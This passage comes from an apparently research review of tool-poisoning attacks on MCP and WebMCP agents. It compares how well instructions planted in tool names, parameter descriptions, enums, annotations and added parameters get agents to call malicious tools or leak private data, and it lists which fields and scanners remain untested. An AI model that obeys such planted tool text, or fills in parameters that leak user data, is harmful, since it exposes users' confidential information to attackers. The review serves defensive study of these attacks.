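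The catalogue's summary table also uses "full-schema poisoning" in a narrower sense, for instructions in the descriptions nested inside the input schema, which Kosman had not tested. Someone who cites the catalogue as evidence for full-schema poisoning could therefore mean an attack through an ordinary parameter description or one through a field where nobody had yet shown that the attack works.

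Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built eight attacks on tool metadata, including one based on a dangerous default, and sent them from a real MCP server to a real client. All eight arrived intact in the text meant for the model, and the results were the same with three independently written server libraries. Rashidi measured what the client received, so the tests did not show whether a model would act on a poisoned default.

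### Newer models and stricter checks

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Kosman's four tests on 2026 models. The closest comparison of clients is by Huang and colleagues, who planted attacks in tool definitions and intercepted the resulting calls in seven applications. They found strong guardrails in Claude Desktop but rated Cursor highly susceptible to several attacks, including one they call hidden parameter exploitation. Claude Desktop runs only Claude models, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the applications.

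Cursor has also changed how its agent loads tool definitions. According to Cursor's *Dynamic context discovery*, the agent now starts with little more than the names of its tools and looks up their definitions in a folder when a task needs them. This gives little protection in Kosman's scenario, where the user asks for a sum and the agent has good reason to look up the adding tool.

According to a support reply in *allMcpTool schema missing arguments field*, a March 2026 bug report about Cursor 2.6, the model now calls MCP tools through a single general tool with an optional arguments field, which it sometimes leaves empty. If the software that runs the model builds its grammar from the general tool's schema, a server's own enum or required list can't restrict what the model writes. The model can still read them, though, and may follow them.

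Clients mostly check the form of the definitions themselves. A reply on Cursor's forum, *Issue ZOD Validation InputSchema*, says that a tool's input schema must have the type `object`, each parameter's schema must itself be an object, and the required list must contain only strings. If one tool is invalid, none of the server's tools appear, which gives an attacker a reason to keep to valid fields. Another user reported that Cursor rejects parameter names containing square brackets (*Top-level properties with brackets in tools/list's inputSchema in MCP are incorrectly rejected*). Kosman's and Pearcy's parameter names used only letters and underscores, so that rule would not have stopped them.

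Companies that serve the models also run their own checks on tool definitions. By January 2026, Anthropic's API was rejecting schemas that didn't conform to the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, according to an error message that Roper (2026) reported in *SQLcl MCP Server* after a previously working server failed. Google's Gemini API rejected an enum on a non-string parameter, as a user found in *HTTP 400 Invalid Argument (Enum schema parsing) with Roblox Studio MCP Server*. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) put a line break and a hidden comment into a tool's name, and Amazon Bedrock, the service they used to reach the models, rejected it.

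The table compares Kosman's results with what Cursor's three listed rules and a full check against the 2020-12 edition would catch:

| Location of the text | Result in May 2025 | Would Cursor's listed rules catch it? | Would a 2020-12 check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of a parameter | Cursor refused the tool | Probably not | Yes |
| Required list | Model tried to act; Cursor refused the call | No | No |
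| Invented key | Worked | No | No |
| Parameter name | Worked | No | No |
| Default or enum | No test reported | No | No |

The answer is "probably not" because the listed rules require only that a parameter's schema be an object, whatever its type field contains. Cursor may well have other checks, since something stopped the poisoned type in 2025. It may also still refuse calls with undeclared arguments. But the stricter rules of 2026 mainly catch an attack that had already failed, and they would let through the two that worked. If those two attacks fail today, the most likely reason is that the models have become harder to mislead.

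### From one success to a success rate

One successful run shows that an attack is possible in a particular client with a particular model. That can justify a fix even if the attack rarely works. If it works on 1% of calls and agents call the tool 10,000 times, the attacker can expect about 100 successes.

A single success is compatible with almost any success rate. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 5%, that chance is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. A researcher who kept trying and published the run that worked could produce the same screenshot whether the attack works 5% or 95% of the time. Trying many different names makes an early success even more likely.

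The result may not carry over to another model either. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same 45 attacks on 18 models in July 2026, and the success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. With differences that large, a success in Cursor with an unnamed model from 2025 is a poor guide to how Cursor would behave with a different model, let alone how another client would.

A useful rerun of Kosman's tests would name the model and repeat each test many times. With 50 runs, a measured rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The rerun would also need a control that uses the same definition with harmless text in the same field. In the parameter name test, making the parameter optional in half of the runs would show how much of the effect came from the name and how much from the required list.

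## Experiments with ordinary schemas: do models follow them?

The demonstrations in Cursor and Claude Desktop did not show how much the text in a schema usually influences models. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured this. Researchers changed one feature of a harmless schema at a time and counted the changes in the models' answers. Attacks through schemas would be hard if models ignored schemas altogether, but a model that follows a harmless schema may still refuse a malicious one.

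### The same definitions in three places

Lin studied structured output, in which a developer gives the model a JSON Schema for its own answer. The model has to fill in the fields, much as it fills in a tool's parameters, but no tool runs. (This schema is unrelated to the one that an MCP server may supply for a tool's results.)

The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four equal groups by how each was argued. One group was for messages that put the conclusion before the reason, such as "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." The others were for messages that put the reason first, gave no reason, or left the reader to infer the conclusion. Lin named the groups `tomil`, `varek`, `selmo` and `drava` so that a model could learn what they meant only from the definitions.

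As a control, Lin first gave the models the labels with no definitions. Nine of the ten model configurations scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 46%, but in the run that Lin examined, it used only two of the four labels, which happened to fit many of the messages.

Lin then put the same definitions in the system prompt, the user's message or the schema's description text. The ten configurations covered six models, four of them tested both with and without reasoning. Each configuration processed the messages five times, in a different order each time. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Its last two columns show results from two further tests, one with conflicting definitions and one with an extra field.

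| Model and reasoning setting | Schema | System prompt | User's message | Correct in system prompt, wrong in schema | Schema with extra reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 77.1 | 89.6 | 74.6 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 80.0 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5, none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | – |
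| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 53.8 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 82.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, none | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 93.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 94.2 | – |

Every configuration did much better with definitions in the schema than with labels alone, so all of them used the description text. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did clearly worse with the definitions in the schema than in the system prompt, by 11 to 13 points. Five configurations did better with the definitions in the schema than in the user's message, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse.

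### When the prompt and the schema disagree

In the conflict test, the system prompt defined each label correctly, but the schema gave each label the definition of a different one. The schema's definitions therefore read normally but were always wrong. A model that followed only the system prompt would score the same as before, one that guessed would score about 25%, and one that applied the schema's definitions perfectly would score zero.

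Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%. Confusion alone would have left it near 25%, so the model must have been following the schema most of the time. GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%, mislabelling about 13 of the 48 messages in an average run, and medium reasoning hardly helped it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 18 to 20 points both without reasoning and with medium reasoning. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 100% to 93.3%, and GPT-5.4 did not fall.

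GPT-5.5 scored 100% no matter where the correct definitions were, so its sensitivity showed up only when the two texts disagreed and would be easy to miss in normal use. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning had made less use of correct definitions in the schema, and wrong ones barely affected them. Newer or stronger models weren't consistently harder to mislead. The strongest Claude model lost the least of the Claude models, but the newest OpenAI model lost the most of the OpenAI models.

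These figures have limited precision because the test set has only 48 messages. Five repeats show that the results are stable for these messages, but another 48 might give different results. The drop for Claude Opus 4.8 is about three messages, so its true size is uncertain. The drops for Haiku and GPT-5.5 are too large for the choice of messages to explain.

### What the model has to write first

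Lin also kept the definitions in the schema but added a required field for the model's reasoning, which the model filled in before it gave the label. Accuracy rose by 15 to 24 points in the five configurations that had room to improve. All five also scored higher than they had with the definitions in the system prompt.

This is probably because a model writes its answer in order, so its written reasoning is already in the context when it chooses the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points even with its own reasoning mode switched on. A schema's author can therefore change an answer by choosing what the model must write first, as well as through the descriptions. In a tool call, a reasoning field would also send the model's reasoning to the server, as Pearcy's parameter did.

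A field's name can have a similar effect. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gave seven small open-weight models maths problems and a schema with one field for the working and one for the answer. The name of the working field was either the neutral `steps` or a whole sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. Constrained decoding forced the model to write the name before the value, so the sentence entered its context even when the prompt didn't contain it.

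When Le changed only the forced name, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose in five models and fell in two. The largest gain was 7.8 points, for Qwen2.5-7B, and the largest loss was 12.1 points, for Llama-3.2-3B. The prompt still called the field `steps`, and this mismatch may have caused the losses. When the sentence appeared in both the prompt and the forced output, one model lost 2 points compared with the neutral version and the other six gained 3 to 14, including Llama-3.2-3B, which gained 8.

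A tool call resembles the version with matching names, because the model reads a parameter's name in the definition and then writes it in the call. But the evidence comes from small models and mostly from one set of problems. On a harder set, Math500, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Descriptions and lists in tool schemas

Lin and Le both used schemas for the model's answer. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow formatting rules in the descriptions of tool parameters. Each of the 750 test cases has a user's request and one function, with a rule in the description of one parameter. The rule might set the number of words or commas in the value, and a program checks whether the model complied.

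No model passed 80% of the cases, but the results varied widely with the type of rule. Claude Opus 4.1 followed all of the rules on title format and 94% of those on word counts, but only 8% of those on spacing. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed 98% of the rules on keyword frequency and 36% of those on letter frequency. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from difficulty with fiddly tasks, such as counting letters, rather than from ignoring the description.

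Skripko had also removed the easiest rules, such as writing everything in capitals, which models followed 90% to 100% of the time. The overall score therefore probably understates how often models follow simple descriptions. On the other hand, Skripko told the models to always call the function, because recent Claude models often stopped to ask the user for clarification. In normal use, such a question would give the user a chance to notice an odd parameter.

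Enums had a stronger effect than most of Skripko's rules. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the schemas of commercial data services. One service accepted at least 18 department names, but its parameter description mentioned only one, as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models wrote a name that the service didn't recognise. When the researchers listed the accepted names in an enum, none of 89 attempts failed. Across all their tests with enums, only 3 of 395 calls contained a value that wasn't on the list. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services, but they released a record of each call.

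Models may also choose from a list even when it doesn't contain what the user wants. Another service described a parameter for a car's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the user asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in 23 of 23 calls, and the service returned plausible results for the wrong request. The list was only part of the description, so nothing forced the models to choose from it. Similarly, a model might pick the shortest period in the storage enum described earlier, even if no software prevented it from writing `none`.

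Descriptions matter less when the rest of the schema is clear. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one set of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 77% of the tasks with the original tools and 78% with all the descriptions removed. Its success rate fell to 36% when the tools in each subject area were merged into one, and to 7% when the model had to look up a tool's parameters before calling it.

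Newer models did better, but even the two closed models' scores changed by 32 points between equivalent schemas. Liu and colleagues measured whether the models could use a tool correctly, not whether they would obey text in its definition. Still, parameter names and structure were enough for most models to complete the tasks, and a client that deleted every description would leave both in place.

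### How a schema affects the choice of tool

An agent may have several tools that can do the same job, and an attacker receives a call's arguments only if the model picks the attacker's tool. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) measured how a tool's definition affects that choice. They tested five models on five tasks: sending an email, checking the weather, placing an order, and opening an issue or a pull request (a proposed code change) on the software site GitHub. They based the variants of the definitions on patterns in 367,174 MCP tools.

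In each trial, the model received a request and two, three or five tools that could fulfil it. The tools differed in only one respect: the server name, the tool name, the tool description or the parameters. Each task had 50 requests, and the researchers rotated the tools so that each appeared equally often at every position in the list. For names and parameters, they compared a common form with a rarer one. A common schema might have separate parameters for a customer, an item and a quantity, while a rarer one might group them in a single object.

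To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of list position, they used a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyse choices among options. The probability that the model picks tool *i* is

P(*i*) = exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*βx*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if tool *i* has the common form and 0 if it has the rarer one. The coefficient *β* measures how much the common form helps, and *γ*ᵢ measures how much it helps to be at position *i* rather than last. The sum covers all the tools offered. For two tools that differ only in form, the sum cancels and, ignoring position, the odds in favour of the common form are exp(*β*) to 1, which is even when *β* is zero.

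With three tools available, the researchers obtained 28 numerical estimates of *β* for changes to the parameters, and in 23 of these the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The median size of those 23 was 3.82, which corresponds to odds of exp(3.82), or about 46 to 1. In a choice between two tools, those odds give a 98% chance of picking the favoured one. The equivalent median for server names was 1.48, or odds of about 4 to 1, and tool names rarely had a measurable effect. Longer descriptions that explained the parameters also made models more likely to choose a tool, though usually by less than a common schema did.

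The figure of 46 to 1 is the median of 23 estimates for very different changes. The odds ranged from less than 2 to 1 to more than 2,000 to 1, and in one case the model favoured the rarer form. Each test compared a common schema with a rarer and often more awkward one. An attacker could lose calls by writing an awkward schema, but would gain nothing from a clear one if the rival tool's schema were equally clear.

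A tool's position in the list could also outweigh its schema, especially when there were only two tools. In the two-tool test for placing orders, Qwen3.7-Plus picked the first tool every time, however the tools differed. GPT-5.4 mini picked the tool with separate parameters in 97% of trials. When two email tools differed in all four respects at once, the parameters had the largest estimated effect in four of the five models.

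### Misleading names and the CC test

Changing a single parameter name could make the models less likely to choose a tool. Li, Qiao and Gao offered two email tools that were identical except that one had `recipient_id` in place of `to`. The models chose the renamed tool in 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the new name was `receiver`. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models weren't simply matching words. The researchers suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like an internal identifier, while the user had supplied an email address.

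The penalty mostly disappeared once both tools had the same parameter descriptions. The tool with `to` then won 50% to 60% of the trials, down from 90% to 99%. A plain description can therefore make up for a misleading name. The test didn't cover clear names with misleading descriptions.

The form of the request also affected which tool the models chose. For pull requests, all five models preferred the tool with separate parameters for a repository's owner and name when the user gave them separately. When the user wrote them as one path, this preference weakened in four models, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tool with a single parameter.

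In another test, one of two email tools had an extra optional parameter, `cc`, for copying in another person. When the user didn't ask for a copy, the models chose this tool in 45% to 63% of trials and mostly picked whichever tool came first. When the user did ask, all five models chose the tool with `cc` in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. They must therefore have compared the parameters with the request before choosing.

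When the tool with `cc` also had `recipient_id` in place of `to`, three of the five models chose it in only 53% to 67% of the trials in which the user wanted a copy sent. In the remaining trials, they chose the tool that couldn't send one.

An earlier study, *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict these results, but both can be right because the two studies made different changes and used different models. *BiasBusters* replaced parts of tool definitions with random text and measured how far the models' choices among five equivalent tools shifted. Scrambling the parameter descriptions had the smallest effect, and scrambling the tool descriptions had a much larger one. The study left the parameter names and structure intact, which are what Li, Qiao and Gao changed. Li, Qiao and Gao also kept the tool descriptions meaningful, comparing a short one with a longer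 one.

Required parameters may also affect which tool a model chooses. Anand and Chattaraj (2026) placed decoys among ordinary tools in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*. One type of decoy copied a real tool but renamed its parameters and required something the agent didn't have, such as an access key. Six commercially hosted models called this type in an average of 0.8% of tasks, compared with 24.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.2% for Qwen3-8B.

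The stronger models probably avoided these decoys because they couldn't supply the missing value, although the new names may also have contributed. If an attacker's tool requires unusual data, a model could therefore call a simpler competing tool instead. Exaggerated descriptions worked better on the hosted models, which called decoys with such descriptions in 21.6% of tasks.

### From harmless schemas to attacks

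Lin's results don't automatically apply to tool poisoning. The developer normally writes both the system prompt and the answer schema, so a model that followed the wrong definitions only misjudged which of two texts from the same source to trust. A tool definition, by contrast, may come from a stranger, and a model could be trained to give it less weight. Lin makes no claim about tool calling, and further tests of answers with several fields found no reliable effect of placement. Many tools have several parameters, so the effect could be weaker for them.

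Li, Qiao and Gao used tool definitions, but all the tools were harmless and none of them ran. In most trials either tool would have done what the user asked, so the schema could influence the model's choice without conflicting with the request. An attacker whose tool is chosen gets the arguments of that call, but the choice doesn't make the model open a private file. Some attacks, such as Invariant Labs' email experiment, don't depend on the model choosing the poisoned tool.

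A model may also recognise that an instruction to steal a key is harmful, unlike a wrong definition of `tomil`. Safety training could stop it from obeying the instruction even if it readily follows the definition. These experiments therefore support only the claim that models take schema text into account, which is one step of such an attack. Testing whether a model would then refuse requires a malicious instruction.

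Experiments with ordinary schemas are more informative about attacks that look like ordinary use. Such attacks, like a parameter for the user's city or an enum with no option to refuse, only need the model to fill in fields and choose from lists. Models differ even in how they do this. In tests by Li, Guo and colleagues with a 20-parameter schema, two models always filled in at least one parameter whose value wasn't available to them, such as a marker for the next page of results, while five others never did.

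## Experiments with poisoned schemas

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models follow poisoned schema text, in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*. They put an attack into one part of a tool definition at a time and counted how often three models called the tool. An attack in the tool description worked on all three models, while one in the input schema worked on at most one model and seems to have made another less likely to call the tool.

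### An extra tool on a web page

WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a web page offer tools to an agent, so the agent doesn't have to click through the page. As in MCP, each tool definition has a name, a description, an input schema and annotations. The attacker in this study controls a third-party script that the page loads, such as an advertising kit, and uses it to register a malicious tool alongside the page's own.

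The agents had four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, checking out a shopping cart and updating a graphics driver. Each task needed three of the page's tools in a fixed order, and none needed the malicious one. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The page ran in a real browser, but add-on software supplied WebMCP support in place of the browser, and the agents ran outside it. Results in ordinary use could therefore differ.

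An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server. The tool sent the data as soon as the agent called it, so in practice the success rate measures how often the agent called the tool.

To compare fields, Lee and colleagues kept the task, the timing and the tool's harmful behaviour the same. In one version, the tool description included an instruction to call the tool before sending an email, so the task was probably the sales report. In another, they added parameter descriptions that encouraged the agent to include sensitive information from the task. A third version used `readOnlyHint`, an annotation suppliers use to state that a tool doesn't change anything. The table shows how often each model called the tool, in percent.

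| Where the attack was | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (neutral tool with a different name) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool description | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Input schema | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tool description and input schema | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Read-only hint | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool description and read-only hint | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the input schema is a "highly model dependent" channel. But they changed only the parameter descriptions, not the parameter names, enums, defaults or required list, so the two zeros in the schema row are not evidence about those fields.

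They don't give the number of runs behind each figure. Every figure is a multiple of 20%, so there may have been as few as five runs for each. With five runs, a model that calls a tool 45% of the time would still never call it in about one test out of 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), and the difference between 80% and 100% would be a single run.

### The missing control

The neutral tool's name in the first row suggested a diagnostic probe. The tool names in all the other rows suggested an audit log, which sounds like something a company would want before a report goes out. No row tests the audit name on its own, so the table can't separate the effect of a field from the effect of the name.

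This matters most for Gemini's 100% in the schema row, the only sign that schema text can get a tool called. Gemini also called the audit tool every time when the tool's only other feature was the read-only hint. The parameter descriptions and the hint may each have led Gemini to call the tool, or it might have called a tool with that name anyway. Lee and colleagues write that the audit name led to "significant attack success rates" even with a neutral description, but they give no figure.

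The results also depend heavily on the setting. The read-only hint alone succeeded 87% of the time on average in the field test, but a condition with the same label averaged 6% in a separate test that covered all four tasks and used a different tool name and description. The success rate of orders in the tool description fell less sharply, from 93% to 59%. A rate of 100% in the field test may therefore be specific to one task and one tool name.

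### Why Claude stopped calling the tool

Claude called the tool in all five runs where only the tool description was poisoned, and in none of the five where the parameter descriptions were poisoned as well. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few runs. If poisoning the parameter descriptions had no effect, the probability that five calls in ten runs would all fall in the runs without it is 1 in 252.

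Lee and colleagues write that GPT-5.4 and Claude "largely ignore" schema text. That fits the results for GPT-5.4, where the poisoned tool description worked in every run, whether or not the schema was poisoned too. But Claude can't have ignored the schema, because across the table it called the audit tool in every run without poisoned parameter descriptions and in no run with them.

The most plausible explanation is that the parameter descriptions made the attack recognizable. An order to call an audit tool before sending a report could be company policy, but an order to call it and include sensitive information looks more like theft. A later Claude model, Claude Opus 4.8, has shown similar suspicion. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 223 explicit refusals in which it cited the poisoned description.

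Claude may instead avoid tools with long or wordy definitions. In another of Lee's tests, the attack was near the start of a 1,203-word tool description padded with references to security standards and privacy law. Claude never called that tool in 40 runs, while Gemini called it 72% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that such padding makes a tool look less legitimate to Claude. But the parameter descriptions may not have been long, and the padded description differed from the ordinary one in content as well as length.

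A missing value is a less likely reason that Claude stopped calling the tool. The decoy tools in Anand and Chattaraj's study required something the agent didn't have, such as an access key, but Lee and colleagues say they added only descriptions to the schema. To determine the cause, Lee and colleagues could give the parameters harmless descriptions of the same length and see whether Claude resumed calling the tool.

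If the suspicion explanation is right, it may also explain Claude's 0% with the schema alone. Claude may have been willing to call the audit tool because of its name, but refused because of what it would have had to enter in the parameters. The schema text would then have had a strong effect on the model, but against the attacker.

### A plausible business name

Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of the tool's name. A tool with a plausible business name had an average success rate of 39% across the four tasks: 55% for GPT-5.4, 50% for Claude and 12% for Gemini. A tool with a neutral name and description had a 0% success rate with all three models.

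Their paper describes this test in two incompatible ways. In discussing the results, they write that the description contained no attack and that the tool succeeded solely because of its name. But in defining the test, they say the description warned of problems later in the task if the agent skipped the tool. Their example is a report-formatting tool whose description warns that unformatted reports may display incorrectly.

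If the warning was there, the 39% combines the effects of the name and the warning, and the name alone might account for much less. Comparing it with the neutral tool can't separate the two effects, because that tool had a different name and no warning. Lee and colleagues also conclude from the neutral tool's 0% that an attack needs both a suggestive name and a poisoned description. The test removed both at once, so it can't show that both are needed, and the conclusion contradicts their own explanation of the 39%.

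Two recent models called the tool about half the time, even though it contained no order to do so. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse here than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which called it in 30% of runs. When the tool description did contain orders, attacks succeeded 38% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 75% of the time against 3.5 Sonnet. So Claude seems to have become better at resisting orders, but not at recognising a plausible extra step that nobody asked for.

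Li, Qiao and Gao found that tool names rarely affected the choice between harmless tools that could do the same job. In Lee's test, no other tool did the same job, and the agent had to decide whether to take the extra step. A name that sounds like part of the process could matter more for that decision.

### Getting called and getting data

An attacker who wants data through a tool call needs the agent to call the tool and to write the data into the arguments. The chance that both happen is

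P(data sent) = P(tool called) × P(data included, given a call)

Schema text could affect either factor. A parameter description mostly explains what to write in a call, so it would probably matter more for the second factor, which Lee's poisoned parameter descriptions were also stated to target. But the field test measured only the first factor, so GPT-5.4's 0% doesn't show that the model would have left out the sensitive information if it had needed the tool for its task. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines a related problem in tests of MCP agents, where the outcome researchers report depends partly on how they label the attack.

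Lee's own defence test shows that an agent can call an outside tool without leaking data. When the researchers restricted which arguments these tools could receive, the agent still made most of the calls, but no data reached the attacker.

*MindGuard* (2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of attack. In the first, a poisoned definition makes the model call a tool that has nothing to do with the user's request. In the second, the model calls the right tool but with arguments the attacker wants. Both attacks use someone else's trusted tool, and the malicious tool never runs. An attacker who collects data through their own tool has an easier job, because the arguments go straight to them.

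### Once the agent calls the tool

In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write batches of malicious tools. They counted how often an agent chose each tool and based the next batch on the most successful ones. The search could change a tool's name, description and parameters, and the resulting definitions contained no orders to the agent.

They then tested the tools on agents in ten lines of work, such as managing investments. Each agent had an invented user's personal details, which its system prompt marked as confidential. The attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools in the targeted version, but neither in the untargeted version. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent called the malicious tool, followed by the percentage of the attacker's parameters that it filled in.

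| Model | Targeted: called | Targeted: filled in | Untargeted: called | Untargeted: filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 94.8 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 94.8 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4 | 81.1 | 23.1 | 23.0 |

The share of calls varied from 23% to 96%, but the share of parameters filled in was always within two percentage points of it. When these models called the tool, they almost always filled in the requested details, despite the instruction to keep them private. The main exception was credit card numbers, which they were somewhat less likely to provide.

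In the untargeted test, a system prompt warning to reject suspicious tools cut GPT-4o mini's call rate from 23.1% to 11.2%. The model still filled in nearly all the parameters in the calls it made, or 11.0% of parameters overall.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may be less likely to disclose private data. Mo and colleagues' main results also don't show which part of the definition was responsible, because the search changed several parts together.

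Zhang and colleagues isolated the parameter for the model's name in their MCP benchmark. Success rates averaged 76.5% and ranged from 36% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 99% for GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The agent had no harmless alternative to the malicious tool, so the result mainly reflects whether the agent filled in the parameter.

When they put a similar tool next to a genuine one and praised the similar tool in its description, the average fell to 42.5%. GPT-4o mini fell from 95% to 5%, probably because it usually chose the genuine tool, while GPT-5 fell only from 99% to 86%. GPT-4o mini was therefore almost as likely as GPT-5 to fill in the parameter, but much less likely to pick the similar tool.

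Instructions in the tool description had an average success rate of 20.2% in the same benchmark. The parameter's rate was nearly four times as high, but this doesn't show that parameters are that much more dangerous. The parameter was for a fact of little value, while the instructions were to do things such as stop a running program or change a phone number in a file. A model has more reason to refuse those instructions wherever they appear. A fair comparison would put a request for the same data in each field.

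Models can also disclose personal data unnecessarily without an attack. In *ToolMinimize* (2026), which involved no attacker, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained at least one piece of personal data that the task didn't require. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks. An experiment with a poisoned parameter therefore needs a control without one, to measure how much the models would have disclosed anyway.

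Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, added a parameter to a tool's schema, with a note on what to write in it. The models supplied the name of the user's workstation in 29 of 30 trials. This result reflects the combined effect of the parameter and the note.

### What other benchmarks vary

Most tool poisoning benchmarks don't compare attacks placed in different fields. *MCPTox* (2025) tests attacks on real MCP servers, but only through the tool description. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* lists other attacks that split an instruction across several descriptions or place it in a tool's output.

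*MCPTox* put attack text written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, and the success rate dropped sharply. An attack that fails in a parameter description may likewise fail because its wording doesn't suit the field. Researchers comparing fields could reduce this problem by writing the best attack they can for each field, as well as testing identical text in all of them.

Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 attacks cover more of the definition, and they classify instructions in schema fields separately from what they call parameter binding. Parameter binding had the highest success rate of any attack type, at 51.9%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary tool poisoning and 24.3% for attacks through annotations. At first sight, these rates suggest that schemas are the most dangerous part of a definition.

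But the 51.9% comes from only 208 results across 12 agent frameworks and 18 models, about as many as a single attack would produce. It is also unclear whether the instruction was in the schema. Shaikh and Montaruli explain that their scanner for tool descriptions missed some attacks because the instruction was outside the description, and others because the scanner didn't recognise the wording. They put both parameter binding and the attack on schema fields in the second group, which suggests that at least part of the malicious text in each was in the tool description.

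They also write that current models may not treat text found only in the schema as an instruction to act on. They don't report a separate success rate for schema fields, so nobody can check the claim against their results or compare it with Gemini's 100% in Lee's test.

The results for newer models also raise doubt about whether the earlier findings still hold. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all had overall attack success rates below 2%, compared with 12.4% for GPT-5.5. Most of the attacks put instructions in a tool description, which these Claude models have evidently become good at rejecting. A parameter that simply asks for data contains no such instruction, and most of the results above for that kind of attack come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

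### Fields that remain unmeasured

The next table shows which fields other than the tool description have a published attack success rate. It separates attacks that get a tool called from attacks that control what goes into the call.

| Field | Getting the tool called | Deciding the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 39% on average, possibly with help from the description | Not measured |
| Parameter description | 0%, 0% and 100% for three models, all with a suggestive tool name | Not measured separately |
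| Parameter name | Not measured separately | 76.5% on average, for a parameter that asks for the model's name; 29 of 30 trials, for an added parameter with an explanatory note |
| Default | Not measured | Not measured |
| Enum | Not measured | Not measured |
| Required list | Not measured | Not measured |
| Type | Not measured | Not measured |
| Parameter title | Not measured | Not measured |
| Non-standard keyword | Not measured | Not measured |

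Kosman reports no success rates for an invented key or the required list, and Shen and colleagues report none for their common examples. Lee and colleagues label one of their tests "title based", but they describe it as a claim in the tool description that the tool is a necessary first step, so it doesn't provide a success rate for instructions in titles.

The most important gap is probably how the parameter description itself affects the arguments a model writes. The description is the natural place to tell a model what to write, and Skripko's harmless tests showed that models often follow formatting rules placed there. Lee and colleagues poisoned this field but recorded only whether the agent called the tool. They could have measured the effect on arguments by putting the same text into a tool that the task required and checking what the agent sent.

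Enums and required lists need a different kind of test because they can restrict a call without containing any malicious text. Nobody has measured how often a model notices that every option in an enum is unacceptable, as in the storage example described earlier, and declines to make the call.

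## What deployed schemas contain and what scanners read

A scanner checks tool definitions for signs of an attack, usually before an agent uses the tools. It also has to let legitimate definitions through, because users who get false alarms every day will ignore it or switch it off. How hard that is depends on what honest suppliers put in their schemas, which two surveys from 2026 partly describe.

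### Different parameters for the same job

Li, Qiao and Gao based the tools in their selection experiments on records of 367,174 tools from five public registries. Some tools appear in more than one registry, so the researchers removed duplicates before examining individual tasks. That left 169 tools named `send_email`, which used 78 different sets of parameters.

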